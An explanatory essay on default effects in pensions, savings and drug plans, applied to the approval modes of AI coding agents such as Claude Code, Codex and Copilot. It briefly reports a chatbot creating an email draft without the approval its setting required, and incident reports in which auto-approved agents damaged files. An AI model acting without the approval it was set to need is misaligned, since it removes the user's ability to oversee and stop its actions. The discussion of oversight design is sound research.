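# Default Effects and Agent Approval Settings

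## Defaults and agent approval settings

A default is the option that applies if a person does nothing. Employers, governments and software companies set one whenever they offer a choice that some people will never make. The usual example is a workplace pension. Under an opt-in rule, a new employee saves nothing until she fills in a form to join. Under an opt-out rule, the employer enrols her and takes contributions from her pay until she fills in a form to leave. She is free to choose under either rule, and the form may be equally short, yet far more people tend to save under the opt-out rule.

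Researchers call a default sticky when people who start there stay there, including people who would have ended up somewhere else under a different default. The default effect measures this as the extra share of people who end up with an option because it was the default. In an invented example, 45 in every 100 new employees join under the opt-in rule and 85 in 100 are members under the opt-out rule, so the default effect is 40 percentage points. The effect excludes the 45 who would have joined anyway, so a high rate of staying is weak evidence of stickiness unless researchers also know what the same people would have done under the other rule.

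An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act on a person's behalf. Its maker has to decide how often it stops to ask for permission by default, though users can usually change that setting. Several decades of research into pensions, organ donation, privacy settings and bank overdrafts might help explain whether users change it, and why.

### What a coding agent does and what it asks

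Most of the evidence so far concerns coding agents, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) defines as tools that use large language models and can call external tools to carry out software development tasks. A developer types a request in ordinary language, such as a request to repair a login page. The agent then reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again, often for many rounds. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code, so a developer who reviews only the code will miss these effects.

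The permission prompt exists to catch such actions beforehand. It is a request by an agent for the user's yes or no before it carries out one action. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, prints a typical example in its documentation. The agent wants to run `npm test`, a common command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The user sees a short description of the action, the command itself, and four possible answers:

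- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`
- yes, and switch to auto mode
- no

When a user selects "Don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code approves the command and saves an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets matching commands run without a prompt in every later session in the same project. Approval of file edits lasts only until the session ends. Users can also write allow-rules themselves, along with rules that always force a prompt and rules that forbid an action.

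### The range of approval modes

An approval mode is a setting that determines which actions an agent must ask about. The three products below offer similar ranges of modes under different names. The comparison draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for the coding agent Codex, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* for the code editor VS Code and its Copilot agent.

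| Who decides whether an action runs | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for most actions | Manual | Read-only, with approval on request | Manual permissions |
| The user, except that file edits inside the project go ahead | Accept edits | Auto preset | no separate level |
| A second model | Auto mode | Auto-review | Assisted permissions |
| Almost nobody | Bypass permissions | Full access | Allow all |

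The rows leave out some differences. Codex's Auto preset lets the agent edit files and run commands inside the project folder, because a sandbox (a barrier that the operating system enforces) keeps those commands away from the rest of the machine and from the network. Codex asks the user before letting the agent go beyond that barrier. The products also differ in how they respond when the second model objects to an action. Copilot asks the user, whereas Claude Code blocks the action and lets the agent try another approach, returning to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

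Auto-approve covers any setting under which actions go ahead without a prompt to the user, whether or not a model monitors them. Monitored and unmonitored modes interrupt the user equally often but differ greatly in risk. A cautious approval default is a preset mode in which the agent instead asks before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Claude Code shipped with one for most of its history. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the preset as deliberately conservative, requiring approval for every file write and shell command, and acknowledged that users could not start a large task under it and walk away.

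Asking the user for approval is still common across the industry. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 prompted users for approval while the agent was running.

### Three things called a default

Discussions of agent settings use the word "default" for three separate things, and it helps to give each its own name.

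The *starting mode* is the approval mode in which a session begins if the user has chosen nothing. It is the closest equivalent to the pension default. Claude Code's starting mode was Manual until August 2026, when Anthropic moved most individual and team plans to auto mode. Claude Code's configuration files still use the value `default` for Manual, so a developer who types `--permission-mode default` gets Manual, which is no longer the starting mode for most users.

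The *preselected answer* is the reply that a single click or keypress gives to one prompt. In VS Code, Microsoft makes "Allow Once" the preselected answer for terminal commands, web fetches and file access. In a support thread for the code editor Cursor, titled *Enter key does not accept MCP tool call approval requests*, a user complained that pressing Enter did nothing when the agent tried to call an outside tool. Someone replied that, after an update, Enter should approve those requests, as it already did for terminal commands.

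Under the *blocking rule*, an action does not run until someone or something approves it. If the user ignores the prompt, the agent keeps waiting.

Only the starting mode and the blocking rule fit the strict definition of a default, since each takes effect when the user does nothing. The preselected answer needs a keypress, but it works like a default because it is the reply that takes the least thought. In these two editors it conflicts with the blocking rule, because the agent's action is blocked if the user does nothing but approved if the user gives the easiest reply.

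A person can abandon the blocking rule without leaving the starting mode. For example, a developer who has used Manual mode since she installed Claude Code might add an allow-rule for every command that begins with `python`. Python runs whatever program it receives, so the agent could then delete a folder or upload a file without prompting her. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. The company regards a rule like the one for Python as practically equivalent to allowing everything. Auto mode sets aside rules that broad and sends the commands to its checking model, so this developer's Python commands would get more scrutiny in auto mode than in Manual.

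Users can just as easily depart from the preselected answer without leaving the starting mode, by granting either more or less permission. In Copilot, where the preselected answer is "Allow Once", a user can open the menu and pick "Always Allow", which relaxes the blocking rule for later sessions, or refuse the request, which uses the rule as intended. Either way, the user remains in Manual permissions.

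Some users leave their settings unchanged but stop reviewing requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. People seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so it is probably more common than reported.

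The approval rule can also fail without the user's involvement. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking while it was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's log tagged the action as not requiring approval. Because the product is closed, they could not determine how often this happens or what causes it. This is another reason to treat a mode's name as a rough guide to what the agent will do.

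The share of users "in Manual" measures only the starting mode, so it is an upper limit on how many users still get the caution that mode was meant to provide.

### Silent and interrupting defaults

The comparison with pensions is limited because a pension default is silent, meaning that an employee can stay in it for thirty years without making another decision. She encounters the default once, perhaps in a letter during her first week, and contributions then come out of her pay whether or not she remembers that the scheme exists.

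A cautious approval default interrupts users, who must keep answering prompts to stay in it. Anthropic gives a figure of dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Wang and colleagues estimate that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, and a practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". None of these is a precise measurement, and Anthropic gave its figure while arguing for fewer prompts, but they are roughly similar in scale. Even at fifty prompts a day, a developer who works 220 days a year would answer 11,000 prompts annually, compared with one letter for a pension default.

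Approval prompts appear to annoy some people enough that they turn them off entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some of the users had knowingly accepted the risk of a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Incident reports overrepresent such users, so they can't show how common this choice is, but they do show why some people make it.

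Each prompt also reminds the user that an approval setting exists. In Claude Code, the prompt often includes an option that approves the command and switches to auto mode. A pension scheme would have a similar effect if it asked its members every few minutes to confirm their latest contribution and included the form for leaving with each request.

### Why people stay, and whether agent users would

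Research on defaults repeatedly gives three explanations for why people keep them. *Inertia* means people overlook the choice or put it off. *Implied endorsement* means they take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. *Effort* can affect the choice in two ways. Switching effort is the one-off work of leaving a default, in steps and in thought, while staying effort is the repeated work or annoyance of keeping it.

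In a pension scheme, the three causes of default effects are hard to tell apart because they all favour staying. Employees who forget about the form, trust their employer's judgement or cannot face the paperwork all end up as members, and staying requires almost nothing of them beyond the contributions. For an agent's user, the same causes may have different effects. Inertia depends on the user not thinking about the choice, and prompts are repeated reminders of it. A user who reads the cautious mode as expert advice might tolerate the prompts for a long time. One who cares mainly about effort would compare a few seconds of switching with thousands of future clicks, and switch.

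Besides knowing that defaults are sticky, we need to know which of these causes would keep users on a cautious approval default, which would lead them to change it, and how much each contributes to the stickiness found in pensions and elsewhere.

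## How researchers separate the causes of default effects

Employees may keep a pension default because of inertia, the effort of changing it, or trust in their employer. Their pension records look the same in each case, so researchers change one of these factors at a time and see whether the default effect shrinks. A simple model predicts the effect of each change.

### A model of leaving a default

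A person who has noticed that she can leave a default will leave if the benefit, as she sees it now, exceeds the switching cost:

β × (b − e) > m + k

- *b* is the benefit of leaving, as she would judge it if the default gave her no hint. It is negative if she prefers the default anyway.
- *e* is implied endorsement, the amount she takes off that benefit because she reads the default as advice to stay.
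- *β* (beta) measures present bias, the extra weight people give to costs and benefits that arrive now. The effort of switching comes today and the reward usually comes later. Someone with a β of 1 weighs the two equally, while someone with a β of 0.6 treats a later dollar as worth 60 cents.
- *m* is the mechanical part of the switching cost, such as finding the form and sending it in.
- *k* is the mental part, the work of deciding what to choose instead.

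The formula applies only to people who have noticed the choice. A person who hasn't noticed it never makes the comparison, so she stays with the default however large *b* is. The formula expands a model with a single benefit and a single cost from *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018).

Suppose an employee puts the total effort of switching at $30 and has a β of 0.6. She leaves the default only if she expects to gain more than $50, since 0.6 × 50 = 30. If she also values leaving $20 less because she trusts her employer's judgement, the threshold rises to $70. The threshold is the same if the other option is the default, so the default decides the outcome for everyone like her whose preference for either option is worth less than $70. The default effect is the share of people with preferences that weak, plus those who never noticed the choice. The same default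 can therefore hold most people in one situation but few in another where preferences are stronger.

This treats the decision as now or never, but most people can also switch tomorrow. Say the employee stands to gain $100. Switching today is worth 0.6 × 100 − 30, or $30, to her. Switching tomorrow seems better today, because the effort is then also in the future and is discounted to $18, which leaves $42. So she plans to switch tomorrow, and the next day she faces the same calculation. Unless a day's delay would cost her more than $20 of the benefit, she can keep postponing indefinitely. Economists call her naive if she believes each time that she will act the next day. A sophisticated person with the same β knows that she would put it off again, and is more likely to act now.

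Procrastination therefore requires that switching take some effort, because otherwise present bias would give a person no reason to wait. It also requires that the reward come later than the effort, which is doubtful when staying with the default takes effort too, as it does for a user who must keep answering permission prompts.

### Designs that isolate a cause

The cleanest way to remove implied endorsement is to assign the default by open lottery. Employees who know their contribution rate was drawn at random have no reason to read it as advice, so *e* should fall to about zero, and any default effect that remains must have another cause. To study endorsement itself, the psychologist Craig McKenzie ran experiments on what people infer from a default.

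Researchers can control for mechanical effort by making it as easy, or nearly as easy, to leave the default as to keep it. Letting people switch with one phone call or one click brings *m* close to zero but does not change *k*, because a person with an easy form still has to work out what to write on it.

Researchers use reminders to test whether inattention causes a default effect. If people keep a default because they have forgotten that they have a choice, a message that describes their current setting and how to change it should lead some of them to switch. A weak response is harder to interpret, since people may not have read the message.

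Researchers can separate inattention from the effort of switching by varying how much people would gain from leaving the default. A large enough gain will lead people held back by effort to switch, but it will not affect those who have not noticed the choice. A study of Medicare drug plans uses the same logic.

Finally, researchers can force a choice by removing the default and requiring everyone to answer. Nobody can then end up with an option because they forgot or delayed. A forced choice also makes every option equally easy to choose and marks none as recommended. The difference between what people choose with a default and under a forced choice therefore reflects several causes at once, and researchers need the other designs to separate them.

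### The savings experiment in Afghanistan

Blumenstock and colleagues used all five designs on one group of employees at Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which already paid its staff through accounts on their phones. In early 2015 Roshan gave 949 employees, from managers and engineers to security guards and janitors, a new savings account called M-Pasandaz. A lottery set the starting contribution at 5% of salary for half of them and 0% for the rest. A separate draw determined whether Roshan would match 0%, 25% or 50% of what the employee saved. Employees could change their contribution to anywhere between 0% and 10% at any time. They couldn't change the match, and they lost it if they withdrew money during the first six months.

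By the end of February, after two paydays, the groups had settled as follows.

| Employer's match | Contributing, started at 0% | Contributing, started at 5% | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 47 points |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 44 points |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 29 points |
| All employees | 28% | 68% | 40 points |

The main result is the 40-point effect, and the match lets researchers express it in money. Without a match, about half of the employees who started at 5% saved. Roshan needed the 50% match to get a similar share of those who started at zero to save. Blumenstock and colleagues estimated that achieving that much participation with matches alone would cost about $88 per employee.

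The match also varies how much employees gain by saving. Among employees who started at zero, participation rose from 1% with no match to 57% with the most generous match, in which Roshan added 50% to every contribution. More than half of the employees offered that match must therefore have noticed the account and known how to join it, so inattention can't explain why nearly all of their colleagues without a match stayed out. Even with the most generous match, 43% still saved nothing. Some of them may have had no money to spare, and others seem to have faced a switching cost that outweighed even this reward.

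Employees had little reason to take the default as their employer's endorsement. At a compulsory training session, human resources staff told everyone that the research team was assigning both rates at random, and then handed out personal cards with the results. If employees had still taken 5% as a hint, some of those who started at zero should have moved to 5%. Only 6 of 472 actively chose that rate, and most of those who opted in went straight to the 10% maximum. In a survey of 428 employees about why they had or hadn't changed their rate, nobody mentioned the employer. However, a quarter of respondents to the final survey doubted that the matches were random or weren't sure. The experiment shows that a large default effect can exist with almost no endorsement, but not how much endorsement adds when an employer chooses the default on purpose, as most do.

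Changing the rate took little mechanical effort too, since an employee could tell human resources in person, by phone, by email or by text message. In a survey midway through, 87% said they fully understood the product, and more than 70% knew that a call to human resources would change their rate. Those figures are good for a workplace scheme, but perhaps a quarter of the staff did not know the simplest way to change their rate.

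### The attempts to unstick people

Almost all switching had stopped by the end of February. Blumenstock and colleagues then tried to get employees who had not switched to change their rate, and counted how many did so on the day of each attempt or the day after. The table also shows paydays, which were natural reminders because everyone received a text message stating how much had gone into savings.

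| Event | Employees | Changed their rate |
|---|---|---|
| First payday | 943 | 22 (2.3%) |
| Later paydays | 936 | 2 (0.2%) |
| Phone survey about their finances | 441 | 3 (0.7%) |
| Text message with current rate and number to call | 224 | 6 (2.7%) |
| Offer of a financial consultation | 469 | 54 (11.5%) |

The small bump after the first payday probably came from people who didn't notice their assignment until their pay changed. After that, reminders had almost no effect. A two-day window would miss anyone who read the text message and acted a week later, but a comparison with employees who got no message also found no clear effect. The reminders came late, after the people most likely to respond had already switched. The results are therefore evidence that forgetfulness wasn't keeping the remaining employees from switching, though attention may have mattered earlier.

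For the consultation, human resources phoned employees and offered to explain the account, review their current rate, calculate what they would accumulate at other rates, and change the rate during the call. Employees could skip any stage, so Blumenstock and colleagues could see which stages were associated with switching. Of the 295 employees who completed the call, 95 asked for help with the calculation. Of those 95, 47 changed their rate, compared with 7 of the 200 who did not ask. Explanations of the product and repeated projections of the current balance had no clear association with switching.

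Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was *k*, the mental work of comparing savings plans. The people on the phone already knew their rate and how to change it. They didn't know what rate would suit them, and a text message doesn't answer that question.

This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the default effect. The researchers randomised the offer of a call, which raised later switching by about 9 percentage points, but they did not randomise the calculation. Employees who were already inclined to save more had the most reason to ask for the calculation, and 49 of the 54 who switched did so upwards. The call also changed several terms of the formula at once. It reminded employees of the decision, reduced the mechanical effort to saying a number aloud, and had them talk to someone from the company offering the account, which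 may have restored some of the endorsement that the lottery had removed. Of the people offered a call, 88% did not switch. Some of them presumably did not want to, since common reasons for not changing included having nothing to save and being satisfied with the default.

The evidence for present bias comes mostly from a separate exercise in which employees chose between real payments at different dates. About 41% of them gave extra weight to the earlier payment. An employee with a β of 1.36, near the patient end of the range, was about 9 percentage points less likely to be at her default in February than one with a β of 0.67, near the impatient end. The model predicts a difference in this direction, but β on its own accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who stayed at the default.

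The researchers also offered some consultations immediately and others a week later. If people put off mental effort, present-biased employees should prefer the later slot. Present-biased employees were about 18 percentage points more likely to accept when the call was a week away, while the delay made almost no difference to other employees. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other differences between employees. One man's account fits the theory better than these figures do. When the trial ended, he said he had meant to change his rate in each of the previous six months but had never found time to work out how it would affect his monthly budget.

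At the end of the trial, Roshan withdrew the matches and asked each employee to decide whether to save from then on, with no option applied automatically. Of the employees who had started at zero and never had a match, 34% said yes. Only 1% of that group had joined unprompted in the first two months, with the same account on the same terms. Some may have said yes because someone was asking, but the jump is hard to explain if people at zero had already considered saving and rejected it.

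In the same no-match group, 50% of those who had started at 5% chose to continue, so the forced choice cut the difference between the two starting points from 47 points to 16. Inertia can't explain the remaining 16 points, because everyone had to answer. Employees who started at 5% were more likely to say they could afford to save, which suggests that six months in the default had changed what they believed about their own budgets. Living with a default can alter *b* in the formula.

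The experiment covered a six-month account at one company, whose staff earned far more than most Afghans. Blumenstock and colleagues also could not rule out every form of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. An employee who came to see her starting rate as normal might have felt any move away from it as a loss.

### The average default effect

A single experiment can isolate causes but can't show how large default effects usually are. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between an opt-in and an opt-out version of the same choice, with a total of 73,675 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

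Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary. If people give $10 on average under one default and $17 under the other, and individual gifts have a standard deviation of $10, *d* is 0.7. Yes-or-no choices have no such natural scale, so researchers calculate *d* from the two percentages using the formula *d* = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the option under opt-out and opt-in. The Afghan result, 68% against 28%, gives a *d* of about 0.82. The average default effect across the 38 yes-or-no comparisons in the pool was 27 percentage points.

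Results varied widely across the 58 comparisons. Of these, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction and 10 showed no significant effect. In the other two, fewer people took the option when it was the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that sampling error explains about 2% of the variation, so nearly all of it reflects real differences between the studies.

One of the two places they looked for those differences was the subject of the choice. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and, less certainly, smaller effects on environmental decisions. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the same researchers suggest that people care less about which search engine they use than about the environment, and that weak preferences are easier to sway. They did not measure preference strength directly, but the explanation fits the model, in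 which a default decides the outcome only for people whose preferences fall inside the band.

To examine what caused the effect, two trained coders read the description of each study and assessed how far its design was likely to have triggered three possible causes: endorsement, ease, and endowment, which is the sense that the preset option is already one's own or the status quo. Effects were larger by 0.32 for each additional point for endorsement on a scale from 0 to 2. They were 0.31 larger in studies where the coders marked endowment as present rather than absent, though that result became borderline under a stricter statistical method. Ease made no difference to the size of the effect (−0.05).

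This finding can be compatible with the Afghan experiment, where endorsement was nearly absent and mental effort seemed to matter most, because endorsement may enlarge a default effect without being necessary for one. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into the null result for ease, because the studies they pooled rarely varied how hard it was to opt out. Real institutions vary this a lot. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. If nearly every study requires only a single tick, pooling them cannot show the effect of requiring a notarised statement. The coders were also guessing at participants' thoughts from written descriptions, and their agreement was only moderate for endorsement and ease. Most of the variation remained unexplained even after accounting for the subject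 of the choice and the coded causes.

### The dispute over publication bias

An average of published studies will be too high if researchers and journals tend to leave disappointing results unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this publication bias and found no sign that it had inflated their average. One of their checks, trim and fill, estimates which results are missing from a lopsided set and adds them back. It added eight studies with large effects, which raised the average to 0.80. They cautioned that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

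The question became more pressing after Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how options are presented but leave every option open. They reported an average effect of 0.45 (later corrected to 0.43) for all nudges and 0.62 for defaults alone. Small studies reported suspiciously large effects, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledged that the true average was probably lower.

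In two replies, researchers argued that the overall effect was much lower. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data by averaging over several models of publication bias, and the overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

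Neither reply gave a corrected figure for defaults alone. Maier and colleagues came closest with an estimate for "structure" nudges, a group that contains defaults along with other changes to how options are arranged. Their correction reduced the estimate from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. For nudges that provide information, they found strong evidence that the average effect was zero. Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their scepticism, but they cited the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so their letter does not add independent support.

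One of the three corrections in their letter was trim and fill, the method that had raised the average for defaults to 0.80. It reduced the average for nudges in general to 0.08. The method has known weaknesses, but it moved the two averages in opposite directions, which is some reason to think that fewer failed studies are missing from the research on defaults than from the research on nudges in general.

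Another critic, the research-methods blog Data Colada, argued that the pooled nudge studies differ too much for their average to be informative. Replication Index's September 2026 reanalysis, *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, attributed the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the observed effects are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative results. Those results may exist, but the same data would also fit if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones.

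Replication Index then calculated that, under the critics' own models, the nudges with positive effects still average 0.26 or 0.44. These averages are less reassuring than they look, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average that depends only on the curve's width. With the widths that Replication Index reports, a true overall average of exactly zero would still produce about 0.24 and 0.40. The stronger part of the argument is that if true effects vary that much, some kinds of nudge could work well even with an overall average near zero.

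Defaults are a good candidate for one of those kinds. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the overall effect of nudges was 0.27, falling to about zero after a correction for small studies. Structure nudges had the largest uncorrected effect, at 0.40, although the difference from other types was not statistically reliable. The two averages for defaults alone, 0.62 and 0.68, are higher and close to each other, but they come from reviews of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between new experiments would be.

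The Afghan trial randomised the default and found a 40-point effect within a single experiment, so correcting the averages for missing studies would not reduce it. Publication bias matters more for predicting the effect in a new setting. The average of 27 points may be too high, and even a correct average would be a poor guide to any one setting, because results range from large effects to reversals. In *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that researchers cannot yet reliably predict whether a given nudge will work, do nothing or backfire.

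## Inertia in retirement and drug-plan enrolment

Inertia means staying with a default because one never makes a choice. Some people have forgotten that they have a choice, or never knew (inattention). Others have thought about it and would rather leave the default, but keep putting off the work (procrastination). Someone who weighs the options and decides that a small gain isn't worth the paperwork is not inert in this sense, because she has chosen to stay.

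A reminder should help inattentive people, but procrastinators already remember and need a deadline. Procrastinators should also leave the default sooner as delay becomes more expensive, while people who haven't noticed the expense won't respond to it.

### Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US corporation that switched its 401(k) plan, through which employees invest part of their pay for retirement, from opt-in to opt-out (automatic) enrolment. Among employees who had worked there for three to fifteen months, 37% took part under opt-in and 86% under automatic enrolment.

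Automatic enrolment also requires the employer to choose a contribution rate and an investment fund. Many participants kept both, although few employees under the old rule had picked that combination. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, report that nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled workers had changed nothing when Madrian and Shea observed them. Some had been at the company for only three months, so the share would probably have been lower if everyone had been there for fifteen.

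When an employer changes the default contribution rate, the rate at which employees cluster changes too. Another company enrolled new staff at 3% of pay and later raised this to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the employer's full matching contribution. Anyone contributing 3% was giving up part of the match. The table shows employees' contribution rates after 15 to 24 months.

| Default rate | Contributing 3% of pay | Contributing 6% of pay |
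|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28% | 24% |
| 6% | 4% | 49% |

About a quarter of the workforce seems to have contributed 3% mainly because the company had put them there.

Madrian and Shea attributed the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. Their before-and-after comparison can't show how much each contributed, but enrolment over a longer period gives some idea of how much of the pattern is due to delay.

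### How the gap closes with time

Much of the participation gap between automatic enrolment and an opt-in rule closes over time, which suggests that many employees who at first stay out under an opt-in rule do want the plan. Across several large employers, Beshears and colleagues found that automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points six months after hiring, but by only 31 to 34 points after three years. At one firm, about 55% of employees under the opt-in rule had joined by their second month and about 80% by their twentieth. Under automatic enrolment, the figure was about 95% almost from the start.

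Roughly a third to a half of the early gap therefore came from people who later joined without a default. This may somewhat overstate the role of delay, because employees outside the plan tend to leave the company sooner, so those still there after three years are probably keener savers than the original group. Enrolment figures also overstate how much the default adds to long-run savings.

A survey at a large US employer in 2001 suggests that many of the late joiners were procrastinating. Of the employees, 68% said they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. When surveyed, these people knew about the choice and had an opinion on it.

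### Present bias and the case for a deadline

The employee who keeps planning to switch tomorrow follows a general rule. Let *c* be the whole effort of switching, mechanical and mental together, and *L* the loss from waiting one more period, which she feels only later. Switching now costs her *c*. Waiting costs her *βc* for the effort next time plus *βL* for the delay, so she waits whenever

β × L < (1 − β) × c

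With a β of 0.6 and $30 of effort, the limit is $20, as in the earlier example. Missing one day of pension saving costs most people much less than that, so joining today may never seem worth it.

Most people eventually join. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which the effort of enrolling varies, since filling in the form is harder in a busy month than in a quiet one. An employee waits for a month when the effort falls below some threshold, and present bias lowers that threshold.

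In an invented example, the effort is equally likely to be anything from $10 to $70 in a given month, and each month of waiting costs $15. An employee with a β of 1 acts in the first month when the effort is below about $52, and her effort and waiting losses together average $37. An employee with a β of 0.6 procrastinates, waiting until the effort is below about $35, and her total averages $43. A deadline that made both act in the first month would cost each $40 on average, so it would help the procrastinator and slightly harm the other employee, who had good reason to wait for a month when the effort was low. The example assumes that the procrastinator foresees her own delays. If she believed she would act promptly next month, she would wait even longer.

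The evidence on deadlines comes from an administrative change that a large American financial services company didn't expect to affect participation in its 401(k). Until November 1997, the company gave new employees 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join. They faced no penalty for ignoring it, but the form came in a packet with others that the law required, and human resources followed up with those who were late. Only about 5% failed to return it. The company then replaced the paper forms, for convenience, with a telephone line that employees could call if and when they wished to join.

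Carroll and colleagues compared about 2,200 employees who joined the company in early 1997 and had to state on a form whether they wanted to enrol with about 2,300 who joined in early 1998 and could enrol by telephone. After three months, 69% of the form group were in the plan, compared with 41% of the telephone group. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 after three and a half. The telephone group took thirty months to reach the participation rate that the form group had reached in three.

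Under the paper system, employees who declined had to wait until the following January to enrol, which may have led some of them to join sooner. That can't be the whole explanation, because the groups' enrolment rates would then have converged within a year. When the company introduced the telephone line, it also made the plan more attractive, such as by adding loans and more funds, which would tend to make the measured effect of the form too small.

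There is little sign that the deadline made people choose carelessly. On average, employees who had to choose picked contribution rates close to those that similar colleagues had reached thirty months after joining under the telephone system. Their choices also varied less after accounting for age, pay, sex and marital status. Carroll and colleagues favour a forced choice when people procrastinate badly and want very different things. They prefer a default when the employer knows better, as with the choice of investment fund.

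Requiring an answer overcomes both inattention and procrastination, so the 28-point gap doesn't show which one had kept people out. A survey at another company provides some evidence against simple forgetting. Researchers mailed questions about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who had not joined the company's plan. Of the 123 who completed the survey, and so must have thought about the subject, 3.3% joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't reply. That 3.3% is only four people, and those who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Still, the result resembles that of the Afghan experiment, in which reminders also had very little effect.

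### Randomly assigned drug plans

In the model, a default that suits people badly enough prompts them to choose, almost as a deadline would, because they lose too much by keeping it. This only works if people respond to how bad the default is. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) tests whether they do, using records from Medicare Part D, the US programme that covers prescription drugs for older people through private insurers.

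The study concerns people over 65 who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In each region they can choose from a set of plans, usually at least five, that charge them no premium. Their payments at the pharmacy are small and the same under every plan, so the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. When they turn 65, Medicare picks one of these plans at random for each person, writes to tell them, and enrols them in it unless they choose another. They can change plan at the start of any month.

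Only 16% of new members chose a plan before their coverage began, and the other 84% were placed in one that Medicare had picked at random. Five years later, 45% had made an active choice at least once. Preference can't explain why so many stayed, because a random draw from five plans would give a person her favourite only one time in five. But some may have read the assignment letter as a recommendation, so inertia may not account for all of the 84%.

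#### Changing the default for people already enrolled

Insurers set new premiums each year, and Medicare then calculates the most it will pay in each region. Members whom Medicare placed in a plan stay there by default if its premium is below that limit. If the premium is above it, Medicare moves them to another free plan, usually chosen at random, unless they object. Insurers can't predict the limit exactly, so it is largely a matter of chance whether a premium ends up just below or just above it.

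Fewer than 1% of members in plans just below the limit changed plan, compared with 97% in plans just above it, nearly all because Medicare moved them. Active switching was only 2.4 percentage points higher in the plans above the limit.

When Medicare was about to move people to a new plan, hardly any chose to keep their old one, though they could have done so for a few dollars a month. Only 0.5% went back to it during the following year. This is evidence against the common explanation that people keep the same insurance for years to avoid the disruption of a new plan, since people with that motive would have paid to stay.

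The few dollars may have mattered, because people often react strongly when something free starts to cost money. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues checked this by looking at members who had originally chosen the same plans themselves. Medicare did not move these members by default, so only the new charge could make them leave. About 20% more of them switched when their plan went over the limit. The charge could therefore account for at most a quarter of the main effect, and the default explains the rest.

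#### Making the default worse

People might still have found any choice too much effort, even the choice to keep the default. Economists call this a friction, and most formal models of defaults rely on one, including the formula for leaving a default. If frictions explain the passivity, a worse default should lead more people to choose.

Random assignment allows a direct test because it gave some people a plan that covered nearly all their medicines and others a plan that left out many. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues ranked the plans available to each person by the share of that person's existing prescriptions they covered. The table compares people assigned a plan from the worst-fitting fifth of their own ranking with people assigned any other plan. Its last two rows are limited to the tenth of people for whom the choice of plan made the most difference. All figures are relative to similar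 people whose default was to keep their current plan.

| Group and assigned plan | Change in drug spending | Extra people choosing actively |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, better-fitting plan | −4.3% | 4.7 points |
| Everyone, worst-fitting fifth | −12.6% | 6.2 points |
| Highest stakes, better-fitting plan | −8.7% | 4.1 points |
| Highest stakes, worst-fitting fifth | −29.8% | 7.8 points |

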